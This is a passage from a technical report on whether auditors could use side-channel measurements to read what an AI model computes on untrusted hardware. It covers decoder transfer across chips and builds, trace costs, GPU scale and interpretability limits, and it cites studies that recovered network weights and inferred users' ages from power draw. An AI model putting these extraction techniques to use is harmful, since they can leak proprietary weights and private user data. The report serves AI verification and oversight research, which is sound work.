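The activations behind a particular answer occur only in that run, so averaging over varied inputs can't recover them. Horváth and colleagues make a similar point about inputs, noting that a security camera never films exactly the same frame twice, so an observer has one chance to record it. Cryptographers use this limit as a defence. In lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) describes a device that uses each key for only two encryptions, one to protect the data and one to generate the next key, which leaves an observer with too little information for differential power analysis.

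A single run contains some repetition. For example, each number in LLaMA-3.2-1B's final hidden state is used in 128,256 multiplications. Each multiplication would serve as a separate measurement if the observer knew the weights, could find every multiplication in the trace and had a noiseless instrument. By the formula, that many measurements would be enough for a K of about 4,600. Multiplying a hidden state in the middle of a model by a matrix with 8,000 rows would provide enough for a K of only about 290. These figures are ideal, but they suggest that a single run might be enough on modestly parallel hardware and too little on a large GPU.

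Profiling moves the repeated measurements to an earlier stage, but the Raspberry Pi decoder was reliable only for words in its training recordings. An auditor usually wants to explain a run because it was unusual, so the training recordings are less likely to include anything similar.

The remaining option is to make the machine repeat the run. This requires the same prompt and weights, and also the same random choices, since language models often pick each token by a weighted random draw. The order in which the chip adds numbers also matters, because it rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A parallel chip that adds the same products in a different order can therefore produce slightly different activations. These differences are usually harmless, but if two tokens have almost the same score, they can change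 which one the model picks, and from then on the two runs process different text.

Averaging over replays, even perfect ones, removes only some of the noise. The instrument's errors and the activity of unrelated circuits average out, but the network's other multiplications repeat exactly, so they do not. After enough replays, the auditor would know the total signal at each moment very precisely but still not know how much each unit contributed to it. Varying the input would separate the contributions, but it would also change the activations the auditor wants to read. The auditor would need another way to separate the contributions, such as more probes or a leakage model that uses the known weights to predict many units together.

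Averaging physical readings over repeated runs is useful only when the auditor can make a suspect machine repeat its work. If the auditor could replay the work on a trusted machine, the probe would be unnecessary. On a suspect machine, the auditor also needs evidence that the replay matches the original, because a machine with an unreliable software record might not run the same computation again.

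## Chip and software diversity: whether a reading transfers

An auditor trains a decoder on a trusted machine, but it has to work on an untrusted one. The two machines will differ even if they are nominally the same. They may have slight manufacturing variations, different software versions or different types of processor.

### Two copies of the same chip

Small differences in the distance between a chip's components change their electrical resistance and capacitance, which changes the signal. A decoder trained on one copy of a chip can learn that copy's quirks along with the patterns that depend on the data. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) describes a decoder that was trained on one device and failed on a second of the same type. A similar decoder trained on 10,000 traces from each of four devices was 99.9% accurate on an unseen one, though according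 to the review, this approach isn't guaranteed to work on the next device. *EM-X-DL* (2020) trained a decoder on ten devices and tested it on ten others. On average, the decoder correctly predicted a part of the encryption key with 256 possible values about 91.5% of the time.

These experiments concerned encryption, but Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026), reports similar tests on neural networks. In one, Meyers's group put voltage sensors on the same reconfigurable chip as a network that classified handwritten digits. They trained a second network to reconstruct the digits from the sensor readings, then gave the reconstructions to the original classifier. It recognised 96.4% of them, compared with 98.7% of the real images. The group had trained the second network on one board and tested it on another, after recompiling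 the design, which changed the layout of its circuits on the chip.

The same method did much worse on the ZCU104, a board with a larger chip. The classifier recognised 73.0% of the reconstructions when the group trained and tested it on one board, but only 55.1% when they tested it on another. The single-board test apparently also kept the same compiled design, so the change of board may not explain the whole drop. The thesis claims that its attacks work across hardware instances. That is fair for the small chip, but the drop on the larger one suggests that transfer may get harder as chips grow.

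Coarse readings can have the same problem. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tried to identify which of ten activities an iPhone was doing. Nominally identical phones differed enough that the researchers had to adapt their decoder to each one.

### Two sessions and two probe positions

An external probe adds another source of variation because nobody can put it back in exactly the same place. Bursztein and colleagues tested this with laboratories in Munich and Zurich whose staff never visited each other. Each team recorded the same encryption program on its own copy of a microcontroller, using 242 probe positions across a 5-millimetre square at two heights. The Zurich team aligned its probe by eye from a photograph.

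The researchers trained a decoder on one laboratory's traces, using every position with a usable signal, and tested it on the other's. It still detected leakage, but with a "significant performance drop". They trained another decoder at the single best position, with roughly five times as many traces. This decoder was more accurate when the probe stayed at that position on the same device, but in the other laboratory it found significant leakage at only one position. For transfer, varied training data therefore mattered more than the amount of data. One laboratory had also unknowingly started with a slightly different version of the microcontroller, and the team confirmed that the two versions behave differently.

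Temperature seems to be a smaller problem. Meyers trained the digit decoder at room temperature and tested it on the second board in a climate chamber. The classifier recognised 96.0% of the reconstructions at 0°C and 94.6% at 70°C.

Changes in clock speed may be harder to handle. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded a multiplication that took 22.5 milliseconds at 1,500 MHz. At 2,400 MHz it would take about 14 milliseconds if its duration depended only on the processor's clock speed. But memory doesn't speed up with the processor, so the parts of the trace where the processor waits for data would shrink less than the rest, and stretching the new trace to the old length would not make the two match. The team avoided this problem by fixing the clock speed. They also used only one probe position and one version of the program.

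### One network built four ways

*Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on software and compiler changes. The researchers took one trained image network, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 89.03% accuracy, and put it on a ZCU104 in several ways. They used FINN, a program that converts a trained network into a circuit with separate hardware for each layer. FINN lets the user choose which parts of the chip store the numbers and which do the arithmetic, without changing the network's structure or weights.

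The researchers stored numbers in either look-up tables or dedicated memory blocks, and did arithmetic in either look-up tables or dedicated multipliers called DSP slices. Look-up tables are small, general-purpose cells that can do both jobs. For each of the four combinations, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the photograph's class. As in the earlier ScaAR experiments, they recorded 10,000 traces and kept a tenth for testing, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

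| Arithmetic | Storage | Photographs per second | Decoder's accuracy on the same build (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | Look-up tables | 1,531 | 34.57 |
| Look-up tables | Memory blocks | 1,378 | 39.60 |
| DSP slices | Look-up tables | 1,538 | 38.10 |
| DSP slices | Memory blocks | 1,522 | 39.56 |

When the researchers tested each decoder on the other three builds, its accuracy mostly fell to about 10%. The highest accuracies were 15.30% and 14.99%, when they swapped decoders between the two builds that used look-up tables for arithmetic. With 1,000 test traces, guessing would typically score within about one percentage point of 10%, so these two builds probably share some pattern, but not enough to be useful.

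Differences in timing cannot fully explain the poor transfer. The two builds with the best transfer differed in speed by about a tenth, while the first and third builds in the table ran at almost the same speed and transferred poorly. The type of arithmetic circuit seems to matter more. Probe position may also have contributed to the failures involving the build made entirely of look-up tables, because the paper's text and one of its captions disagree about where the researchers measured it, but that would not explain the failures among the other three builds.

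Three differences between the experiments may explain why this result differs from the digit decoder's success after recompiling. Recompiling mainly rearranged the same kinds of parts, whereas Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues replaced some parts with different kinds. The digit experiment also used sensors inside the chip, which measure the shared power supply and may depend less on where each circuit sits. Finally, handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs.

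Changing the weights did less damage. When Meyers's group retrained the digit network from a different random start and kept the old decoder, the classifier still recognised 92.8% of the reconstructions. A developer might therefore be able to update a model's weights without invalidating every decoder, as long as the architecture and compiled form stay the same. No one has tested this on anything larger than a small image network.

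### Folding

FINN also lets the user choose how much of a layer to compute at once. If a layer has 64 units and the chip has room for 64 processing elements, the chip can compute all the units together. With 16 elements, it computes them in four groups, one after another. This technique, called folding, saves space on the chip but takes more clock cycles.

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues tested three levels of folding on the photograph network:

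| Folding | Photographs per second | Decoder's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 241 | 26.60 |
| Medium | 1,531 | 39.20 |
| Low | 3,144 | 50.20 |

The most parallel design was the easiest to read. The class of a photograph affects many units, so their combined activity can be part of the signal. Parallel work hides information when the goal is to read a single unit, because the activity of the other units is then noise.

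If every unit draws slightly more current for photographs of dogs, K units working at once produce a total difference K times as large as one unit's, while the instrument's noise stays the same. Folding spreads that difference over more samples, each with its own instrument noise, so the overall evidence is weaker. This advantage of parallel designs disappears if the photographs make some units draw more current and others less, because the differences partly cancel.

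The experiment does not establish that this is the cause. The location of the strongest emissions changed with the design, so the researchers measured the high-folding version at a different place on the board from the other two. Folding also makes traces longer, and the decoder may have performed poorly on long traces. The comparison between medium and low folding is more reliable because both were measured at the same place.

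The medium-folding design ran at exactly the same speed as the first build in the earlier table, so it was probably the same design. But the decoder's accuracy was 39.20% in one experiment and 34.57% in the other. That gap is almost as large as the whole range among the four builds, so the small differences between those builds are weak evidence of which parts leak more. The 11-point gap between medium and low folding is harder to explain by such variation.

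### Number formats

The same value can produce different signals in different number formats. In a common 8-bit integer format, 5 is 00000101, which has two ones, and −5 is 11111011, which has seven. In 16-bit floating point, 5 has three ones and −5 has four, because only the sign bit changes. A chip whose signal follows the number of ones would therefore respond strongly to a change of sign in the first format and only slightly in the second. A decoder that relied on this difference would fail if the format changed from integer to floating point. The new format may also need different instructions or circuits, which would change the timing.

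Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) measured how visible such changes are in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*. They used FINN to build eight versions of a five-layer digit-recognition network, combining 4-bit or 6-bit numbers with four levels of parallelism. Their best classifiers identified these settings with about 97% accuracy from a single trace, and were almost always right after averaging four traces with different inputs. During the measurements, the board was running Linux and each layer of the network was processing a different image.

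A different number format can change the trace without changing how much it leaks. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues compared two versions of their photograph network. Both had 1-bit weights, but one had 1-bit activations and the other had 2-bit activations. The 2-bit version took longer to run, but t-tests showed similar leakage in both. The researchers did not test whether a decoder trained on one version would work on the other.

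### Identifying the build first

If builds are easy to tell apart, an observer can identify the build first and then choose a decoder trained for it. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise their four builds from 1,000 traces of each, and it made no mistakes on the test set.

Meyers's group showed how much this can help when they tried to infer the number of units in a layer. A classifier trained on unfolded networks with 16, 20 or 32 units per layer was right 44% of the time on folded networks on a second board, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Adding folded networks to the training data raised accuracy on the second board to 79% at best. When the group first identified the level of folding and then used a classifier made for that level, accuracy reached 100% for fourfold folding, the case they show.

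The classifier that identified the folding also transferred well between boards. It was at least 98% accurate on the second board at room temperature and at least 93% accurate between 0 and 70°C. But a version trained only on fully connected networks fell to 36% on a convolutional network, and it recovered only after the group added convolutional networks to the training data. The method therefore depends on training data that includes networks similar to the target.

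### Different kinds of processor

ScaAR worked on both a reconfigurable chip and a Raspberry Pi, so Liu and colleagues call it "implementation-agnostic". But they trained a new decoder for each device and network, so only the method transferred.

There is little reason to expect a decoder trained on one type of processor to work on another. Liu and colleagues sampled a reconfigurable chip and a Raspberry Pi 2.5 billion times a second. This gave 25 samples per clock cycle on the reconfigurable chip, which ran at 100 MHz, but only about four on the Raspberry Pi, which ran at 600 MHz. The order of operations also differs between types. On an ordinary processor, the program largely sets the order, although the operating system may interrupt it. A GPU's scheduler selects which group of threads runs next, while a TPU, Google's type of AI chip, passes numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers.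 On a reconfigurable chip, the circuit itself can change. None of these studies tested a trained decoder on a different type of processor.

Correlation with predicted signals avoids some of these problems because it needs no training device. Its predictions still depend on how a particular chip and kernel handle the numbers, so an observer has to reverse-engineer those details again after each change instead of collecting more training traces.

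### The labelling burden for a fleet

If no decoder transfers, an auditor needs a separate profile for every combination of chip, software and model:

total traces = chip types × kernel versions × models × traces per profile

Lomet and colleagues used a formula of this kind for their eight versions. They needed 800 × 4 × 2 = 6,400 traces.

Suppose an operator uses four types of chip, runs five models on each and updates its kernels every month. It would then need 4 × 5 × 12 = 240 profiles a year. Suppose also that one measurement station records one trace a second continuously. That rate is optimistic, since Liu and colleagues took between 2 and 30 hours to profile each network and image set, usually with 10,000 traces. The first three rows of the table use trace counts from studies of small systems. The last row assumes that the Raspberry Pi decoder would need 2,415 traces for each of the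 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, the same number it had for each of its 50 words.

| Reading | Traces per profile | Traces per year | Recording time for one station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism and number format, per configuration (Lomet and colleagues) | 800 | 192,000 | 2 days |
| One of ten image classes (Liu and colleagues) | 10,000 | 2.4 million | 28 days |
| One of 50 words (Alhalawani and colleagues) | 120,750 | 29 million | 335 days |
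| Any token, at the same rate per token | 310 million | 74 billion | About 2,400 years |

The first three rows are manageable for a large company, which could run several stations at once. Software can supply the labels automatically, so the work takes mostly machine time. But larger chips might need more traces per profile, and identifying one of 50 words falls far short of explaining a decision.

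The last row is unrealistic because a good decoder wouldn't need examples of every token. Meyers offers some support for this with a decoder that reconstructed speech from a chip's voltage. His group left five of 35 words out of training at a time. On average, a speech classifier recognised 74.4% of all the reconstructed words, compared with about 81% when training covered every word. If the 30 familiar words stayed at 81%, the classifier recognised about 35% of the five unfamiliar ones, compared with 2.9% expected from guessing. The decoder had evidently learned something about sound that applied to new words, but it was much less reliable on them.

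Partial transfer between profiles would also reduce the total. The 2024 review reports that adapting a trained decoder takes far fewer traces than starting again, and Bursztein and colleagues cite a method that uses unlabelled traces from the target device. If each of the 20 pairs of chip and model needed one full profile of 120,750 traces, and each of its 11 later updates needed a tenth as many, the yearly total for the 50-word reading would fall from 29 million traces to about 5 million, or 59 days of recording. The tenth is an assumption, because the studies of neural networks described here have not tested adaptation after a kernel update.

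Training on several copies of each chip need not increase the number of traces, because the auditor can divide the same total among the copies. It does require more boards and more time moving probes. The operator could help by freezing the kernels on audited machines, which would reduce the 240 profiles to 20. The auditor would still have to check that a suspect machine was running the frozen kernels.

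## Model size: how much computation stands behind each sample

The amount of arithmetic behind each sample is a difficulty even for a decoder trained for exactly the right chip and kernel. This amount can be counted in multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, Alhalawani and colleagues recorded 11.25 million samples during 263 million multiply-adds, or about one sample for every 23 multiply-adds.

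A data-centre accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second completes 5 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds a second, because manufacturers count each multiply-add as two operations. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues sampled a small GPU 20 billion times a second. At that rate, each sample of the accelerator would cover 25,000 multiply-adds.

Current chips are much faster than that. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which comes to 875,000 multiply-adds per sample, about 37,000 times as many as on the Raspberry Pi. With 8-bit numbers the figure is 437,500, and with 16-bit numbers it is 100,000. (The company also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that figure applies to sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.)

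These are peak rates, and a chip that generates text for one user runs far below them because, for each new token, it has to fetch the weights from memory and uses each one only once. A Rubin GPU can read 19.2 terabytes a second, or 38.4 trillion 4-bit weights, so each sample would cover about 1,920 multiply-adds. To reach its peak rate, the chip would have to use each fetched weight for about 456 users.

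Neither calculation uses the number of weights in the model. A larger model on the same chip takes longer to produce a token, so its trace is longer, but the number of multiply-adds per sample depends on the chip and its load.

Fast sampling also makes the comparison look more favourable than it is. If the GPU's clock runs at 2 GHz, ten samples fall within each cycle and mostly measure the same switching. The Raspberry Pi did about eight multiply-adds per clock cycle. The Rubin GPU would do 19,200 per cycle for a single user and 8.75 million at its peak, about a million times as many as the Raspberry Pi.

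### Weights and hidden states

Summing many operations doesn't necessarily destroy the information an observer wants, so these numbers don't by themselves rule out reading a large chip. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the decoder succeeded using an image with only one pixel for every 4,000 multiply-adds, rather than the raw samples.

The argument is strong for individual weights. Each weight in the last layer of the Raspberry Pi's model was used in one of the 263 million multiply-adds for a token. By the earlier estimate of 28 traces for each unit switching at once, reading one weight from a Rubin GPU at its peak would take about 245 million traces, even with a perfect leakage model and no instrument noise. With one user and evenly spread work, it would take about 540,000. A probe that received its signal mainly from one part of the chip would need fewer.

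The argument is weaker for a hidden state, because the chip keeps reusing the same few thousand numbers. Each number in the Raspberry Pi's final hidden state took part in one of every 2,048 multiply-adds. In a model with a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, the share would be one in 8,192. This share depends on the hidden state's width and doesn't fall when the chip gets faster.

A faster chip does leave the observer with fewer samples, though. Suppose it multiplies a hidden state of d numbers by a matrix with m rows, which takes d × m multiply-adds. If each sample covers r of them, the recording has d × m / r samples, so

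samples per number = m / r

Batching doesn't change this formula, because the multiply-adds and the unknown numbers both grow in proportion to the number of users. The table applies the formula to a vocabulary matrix the same size as the one in the Raspberry Pi model, and to a smaller matrix like those in a model's middle layers.

| Setting | Multiply-adds per sample | Samples per number, 128,256 rows | Samples per number, 8,192 rows |
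|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | 23 | 5,500 | 350 |
| Rubin GPU, one user | 1,920 | 67 | 4.3 |
| Rubin GPU, peak load | 875,000 | 0.15 | 0.009 |

In the last row, the observer has fewer samples than unknown numbers, so even a noiseless recording could not determine all of them by itself. The middle row is less discouraging, but ten samples per clock cycle do not give ten independent readings, so the smaller matrix would provide less than one useful reading per number. A layer usually multiplies the same hidden state by several matrices, which helps somewhat. Separate probes over different parts of the chip would help more, because each would add its own samples.

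An observer may need only a small fraction of a model's numbers. Fu and colleagues tested in software how much of a model's fixed-size memory they needed to infer a private fact. They took 8,192 numbers, or 0.15% of this memory, from a small language model, rounded each to eight bits and kept only the count of ones in each. From these counts, a simple classifier identified which of four facts applied to an unfamiliar person in 69% of cases in one run and 83% in another. It also identified which of four response rules the model had received in every case. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either task. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the counts, which range from 0 to 8, accuracy fell to between 37% and 42% for the facts and to about 70% for the rules. With 32 numbers chosen for the task, the classifier identified the fact in 75% of cases.

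This redundancy is the best reason to think that some features could remain readable on a large chip. However, the classifier received each count separately, whereas a probe receives thousands added together. The experiment shows that a small, rough part of a model's memory can be informative, but not that a probe could obtain that part.

### From 288 weights to a trillion

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recovered 288 weights from a GPU's matrix units. A model with a billion weights has about 3.5 million times as many, and one with a trillion has about 3.5 billion times as many. The simplest extrapolation multiplies the time per weight by the number of weights, as in the earlier estimate for 16-bit weights. *Kraken* doesn't report the time per weight, but in *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues needed about five minutes of analysis for each 8-bit weight. At that rate, a trillion weights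 would take one machine about 9.5 million years.

However, the required arithmetic can't have taken most of those five minutes. Correlating 300,000 traces with predictions for 256 candidates, at 32 points in each trace, takes about 2.5 billion multiply-adds, which a Rubin GPU could do in about a microsecond at its 16-bit peak. Better software could therefore make the analysis far faster, for example by loading the traces once and testing many weights together.

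The number of candidates can have the opposite effect. An observer who can't choose the inputs, as with a language model, may have to guess four 8-bit weights at once, which gives 4.3 billion combinations. The table compares the five-minute rate with the arithmetic alone in each case.

| Method of estimation | 288 weights | 1 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes per weight on one machine | 1 day | 9,500 years | 9.5 million years |
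| Arithmetic on one Rubin GPU, one weight at a time | Under 1 millisecond | 20 minutes | 14 days |
| Arithmetic on one Rubin GPU, four weights at a time | 25 minutes | 160 years | 160,000 years |

All three rows assume that 300,000 traces are enough for every weight. The last two also assume that the GPU runs at peak speed and that generating the predictions takes no time. With a thousand GPUs, guessing four weights at a time would take about two months for a billion weights and 160 years for a trillion. So the difficulty depends much more on whether the observer can isolate a weight than on model size alone.

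Recording would be a smaller problem, because the same set of traces can be used for all the weights. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can read 1,400 terabytes a second from memory, so it could read a trillion 4-bit weights in about 0.36 milliseconds. With one probe per GPU and one byte per sample, 300,000 passes would take under two minutes of computation and produce about 150 terabytes of data.

The task could also be harder or easier if other assumptions are wrong. An outsider needs one layer's weights to calculate the next layer's inputs, so different machines could not work on different layers at the same time. An auditor with a software copy of the model could calculate all the inputs directly. The task would also be easier if the model were a public one customised with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small number of weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that an observer would then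 need to recover only those weights.

### A model spread over many chips

A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. The model therefore needs at least two GPUs, and operators often use more to increase speed and store users' conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes 72 GPUs connected so that they behave as a single accelerator. Each GPU contains two large dies, so observing all 72 GPUs would mean observing 144 dies.

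The simplest way to divide a model is by layer. With 80 layers and four GPUs, the first GPU might run layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. A probe on the second GPU could pick up the complete hidden state at each of its layers, so an auditor interested in only one layer would need to record only one GPU. To follow a token through the whole model, the auditor would need a probe on every GPU and a record of when each one passed the token on. These times would not have to be very precise, because the GPUs process the token one after another.

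Operators can also split each matrix across several GPUs, which then work on the same token at once. If each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the rows, every GPU receives the whole hidden state but uses each number only an eighth as often. If each holds an eighth of the columns, it receives only an eighth of the hidden state, and the GPUs add their partial results. An observer would have to record all eight GPUs to recover the full signal. Matching the recordings cycle by cycle at 2 GHz would require timing accurate to half a nanosecond, about the time a signal takes to travel ten centimetres along a cable.

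Many large models are divided into experts, which are alternative blocks of weights. A small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token, and operators can put different experts on different GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for any one token, as its name indicates. Recovering the weights takes longer in such models because most are idle in each pass. But the content of a conversation affects which experts run, which may make that content easier to infer from the hardware.

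Fu and colleagues used this effect to infer users' ages from the power draw of an A100. Each batch contained one session of interest and 15 copies of a reference session. At every layer, the copies all used the same six experts for a token. If the session of interest needed two experts outside that set, the GPU had to run eight experts instead of six. Across 40 layers and eight tokens, a batch containing only the reference session required 1,920 expert computations, and any extra computations made the run longer.

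The observer received one power reading every 20 milliseconds, so each reading covered many billions of multiply-adds. The readings still showed when a run ended, because the researchers repeated the same computation until it lasted tens of seconds. They compared each session with four reference sessions and used the differences in running time to estimate the user's age. An observer can therefore detect some effects of a model's internal state even when each reading covers this much computation, but only if the state changes how much work the chip does.

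GPUs that share a model must also exchange hidden states. At the 3 terabytes a second that NVIDIA lists for a Rubin GPU's links, a hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes about 5 nanoseconds to send, long enough for an observer to take roughly a hundred samples. Other computation may continue during the transfer, so the observer would need to know exactly when the transfer occurred. A direct tap on the link could copy the numbers exactly if the operator did not encrypt them, but this would be a digital record rather than a side channel.

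### Mixed batches and changing schedules

A service normally processes many users' requests together, and these requests share only the model's weights. A larger batch can help an observer read a weight, because each weight is multiplied by more inputs in every trace. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest combining these extra multiplications but leave the idea for future work. If the observer wants to read one user's activations, however, the other users' activations are noise. If 456 users contribute equally and independently, a perfect prediction of one user's share would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the total signal.

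The A100 experiment avoided this problem by using known companions. To see how much they helped, suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses six at random. If the other 15 tokens in the batch all use the same six, a new token activates 5.4 additional experts on average. If their experts are independently random, the average falls to 1.4. With 127 independent companions, it is about 0.00002, because nearly every expert is already active. The new token still adds a little work to its six experts, but each already handles about 12 other tokens.

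An auditor could request a dedicated run, in which the GPU processes the session of interest alone or with other sessions whose inputs the auditor knows. This would greatly reduce the competing activity, but a GPU that could otherwise serve hundreds of users would serve one. If the session had already run in a mixed batch, the auditor would also be measuring a replay, not the original run.

Schedules also change quickly. A serving program may add and remove requests between tokens, so a conversation's place in the batch can change from one token to the next. The GPU may also assign the work to different multiprocessors. An observer would need a log of which request each GPU was processing at every moment, but the operator's software normally produces that log, so it may be as doubtful as the rest of the software record. The recording could provide a partial check. In *Kraken*, Horvath and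 colleagues could count generated tokens from a distance and saw that larger batches took longer, though not in proportion to their size. Token counts and timing could expose a log with the wrong number of steps, but probably not one that had swapped two similar requests.

### Low-precision numbers

Lower precision lets a chip do more multiply-adds per sample, each involving fewer bits, so the signal from any one of them tends to be smaller. But each weight is easier to guess, because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, while a 16-bit weight has 65,536. This advantage disappears if the observer has to guess several weights together, since eight 4-bit weights have the same 4.3 billion combinations as four 8-bit ones.

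Converting weights to low precision can itself reveal something about them. Programs often divide the weights into blocks and scale each block so that its largest weight, ignoring the sign, takes the largest available value. Horvath and colleagues observe that someone who knows this rule knows, before measuring anything, that the extreme value occurs in every block. That person does not yet know which weight has that value, or the scale that converts it back to an ordinary number.

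An observer needs to know the number format, the block size and how the kernel combines products. A cooperative developer could easily provide these details. The main obstacle would then be the amount of arithmetic the chip does at once.

### The volume of data

Horvath and colleagues do not give the precision of their oscilloscope recordings, so these estimates assume one byte per sample. At 20 billion samples a second, one probe would produce 20 gigabytes a second, or 72 terabytes an hour. Recording 1,000 chips for a day with one probe each would produce about 1.7 exabytes, or 1.7 million terabytes. Ten probes per chip would produce ten times as much.

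The table compares this with slower kinds of recording from the studies above, assuming four bytes per sample for the radio receiver and the power readings.

| Recording | One chip for an hour | 1,000 chips for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Oscilloscope, 20 billion samples a second | 72 terabytes | 1.7 exabytes |
| Oscilloscope, 5 billion samples a second | 18 terabytes | 430,000 terabytes |
| Radio receiver, 4 million samples a second | 58 gigabytes | 1,400 terabytes |
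| Power reading every 20 milliseconds | 0.7 megabytes | 17 gigabytes |

If one probe on each of a rack's 72 GPUs recorded continuously at full speed, the recordings would fill all 20.7 terabytes of the GPUs' memory in about 14 seconds. Yet each probe would record only one byte for every 960 that its GPU can read from memory.

Researchers avoid the problem by recording short windows. Fillo and colleagues captured 24,400 samples per trace, close to the limit of their recorder, and analysed only the first 1,000. An auditor could similarly record randomly chosen tokens. If these covered a thousandth of the running time, the cluster's daily total at the highest rate would fall to about 1,700 terabytes. The auditor could also keep the last few seconds in a temporary store and save them only when something unusual happens, but would need a way to recognise the event before the store was overwritten.

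Converting each trace into a smaller summary as it arrived would also save space. The images used in the Raspberry Pi experiment had about 170 times fewer values than the raw traces, and the same reduction would bring the cluster's daily total to around 10,000 terabytes. But the auditor would have to choose the summary in advance and could not return to the raw signal if a later question depended on something the summary left out.

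## From a recovered signal to an explanation

Even if an auditor could overcome noise, parallel work and data volume and record every switch on a chip without error, they would still have to work out what the recording meant. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much one can learn from perfect data by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely.

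### A chip with nothing hidden

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had removed the packaging from several copies, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used this wiring to simulate the chip as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

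They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts of the chip, such as the registers or the circuit that does arithmetic. They wanted to know whether the methods would lead anyone to this description.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple function, such as addition, that isn't specific to any game. They call the finding "grossly misleading" because a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

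The recordings were no easier to interpret. The researchers plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, and found a few transistors that responded strongly to particular levels. But none of the five examples they show was directly involved in setting the brightness.

Another of their analyses resembled a probe measurement. They added up the switching around a point on the chip, giving less weight to more distant transistors, and smoothed the total over time. The resulting signals had rhythms that differed by region, as brain signals do, but these rhythms were by-products that revealed little about how information moved through the chip. The researchers then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator,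 where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it did not detect the influence in the opposite direction.

The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Without the list of known signals, they could not have identified what any of the patterns represented.

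The test was harsh in some respects, because the chip only started the games and the researchers did not control the code it ran. They point out that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, and that someone who already suspected it contained adders could have searched for them. They blame the methods and do not claim that measurement can never explain a chip.

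### Better experiments and better test subjects

The experiment with disabled transistors follows a long tradition of studying damage. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, so she learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how the computer works.

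Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that damaging one thing at a time is part of the problem. They studied a tiny network that averaged 337 points at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random play. Removing a unit they call neuron 0, along with all its connections, had little effect. Yet removing only the neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single change. Presumably that connection restrained the neuron, and without it the neuron disrupted the others.

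The researchers then removed many different combinations of units. They calculated each unit's Shapley value, which is the average change in score from removing it along with others. Neuron 0 was the most influential unit by this measure. The method works better, but it requires a lot of computation. A system with N parts has 2^N combinations. For the 3,510 transistors of the 6502, that number has more than a thousand digits. Fakhar and Hilgetag avoided this problem by sampling 1,000 random orderings. The ranking only identified the influential units, and they still had to examine the network's connections to find out what those units did.

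*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that a microprocessor is the wrong test subject for neuroscience methods. An artificial network is more like a brain, because its units add up weighted inputs, many units work in parallel, and it learns its abilities through training. Methods that fail on a processor might therefore succeed on a network. Lindsay proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the results of new experiments, which are easy to run on a network because researchers can observe and change everything in it. She also warns that researchers still struggle to explain what networks do, even with complete access.

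Unlike someone studying an unknown chip, an auditor with the chip's design and the kernels could convert a perfect recording of the transistors into the neural network's exact weights and activations. But software access already provides those numbers, so the auditor would face the same difficulties as other interpretability researchers.

### Many features in few numbers

One unit's activation often has no single meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

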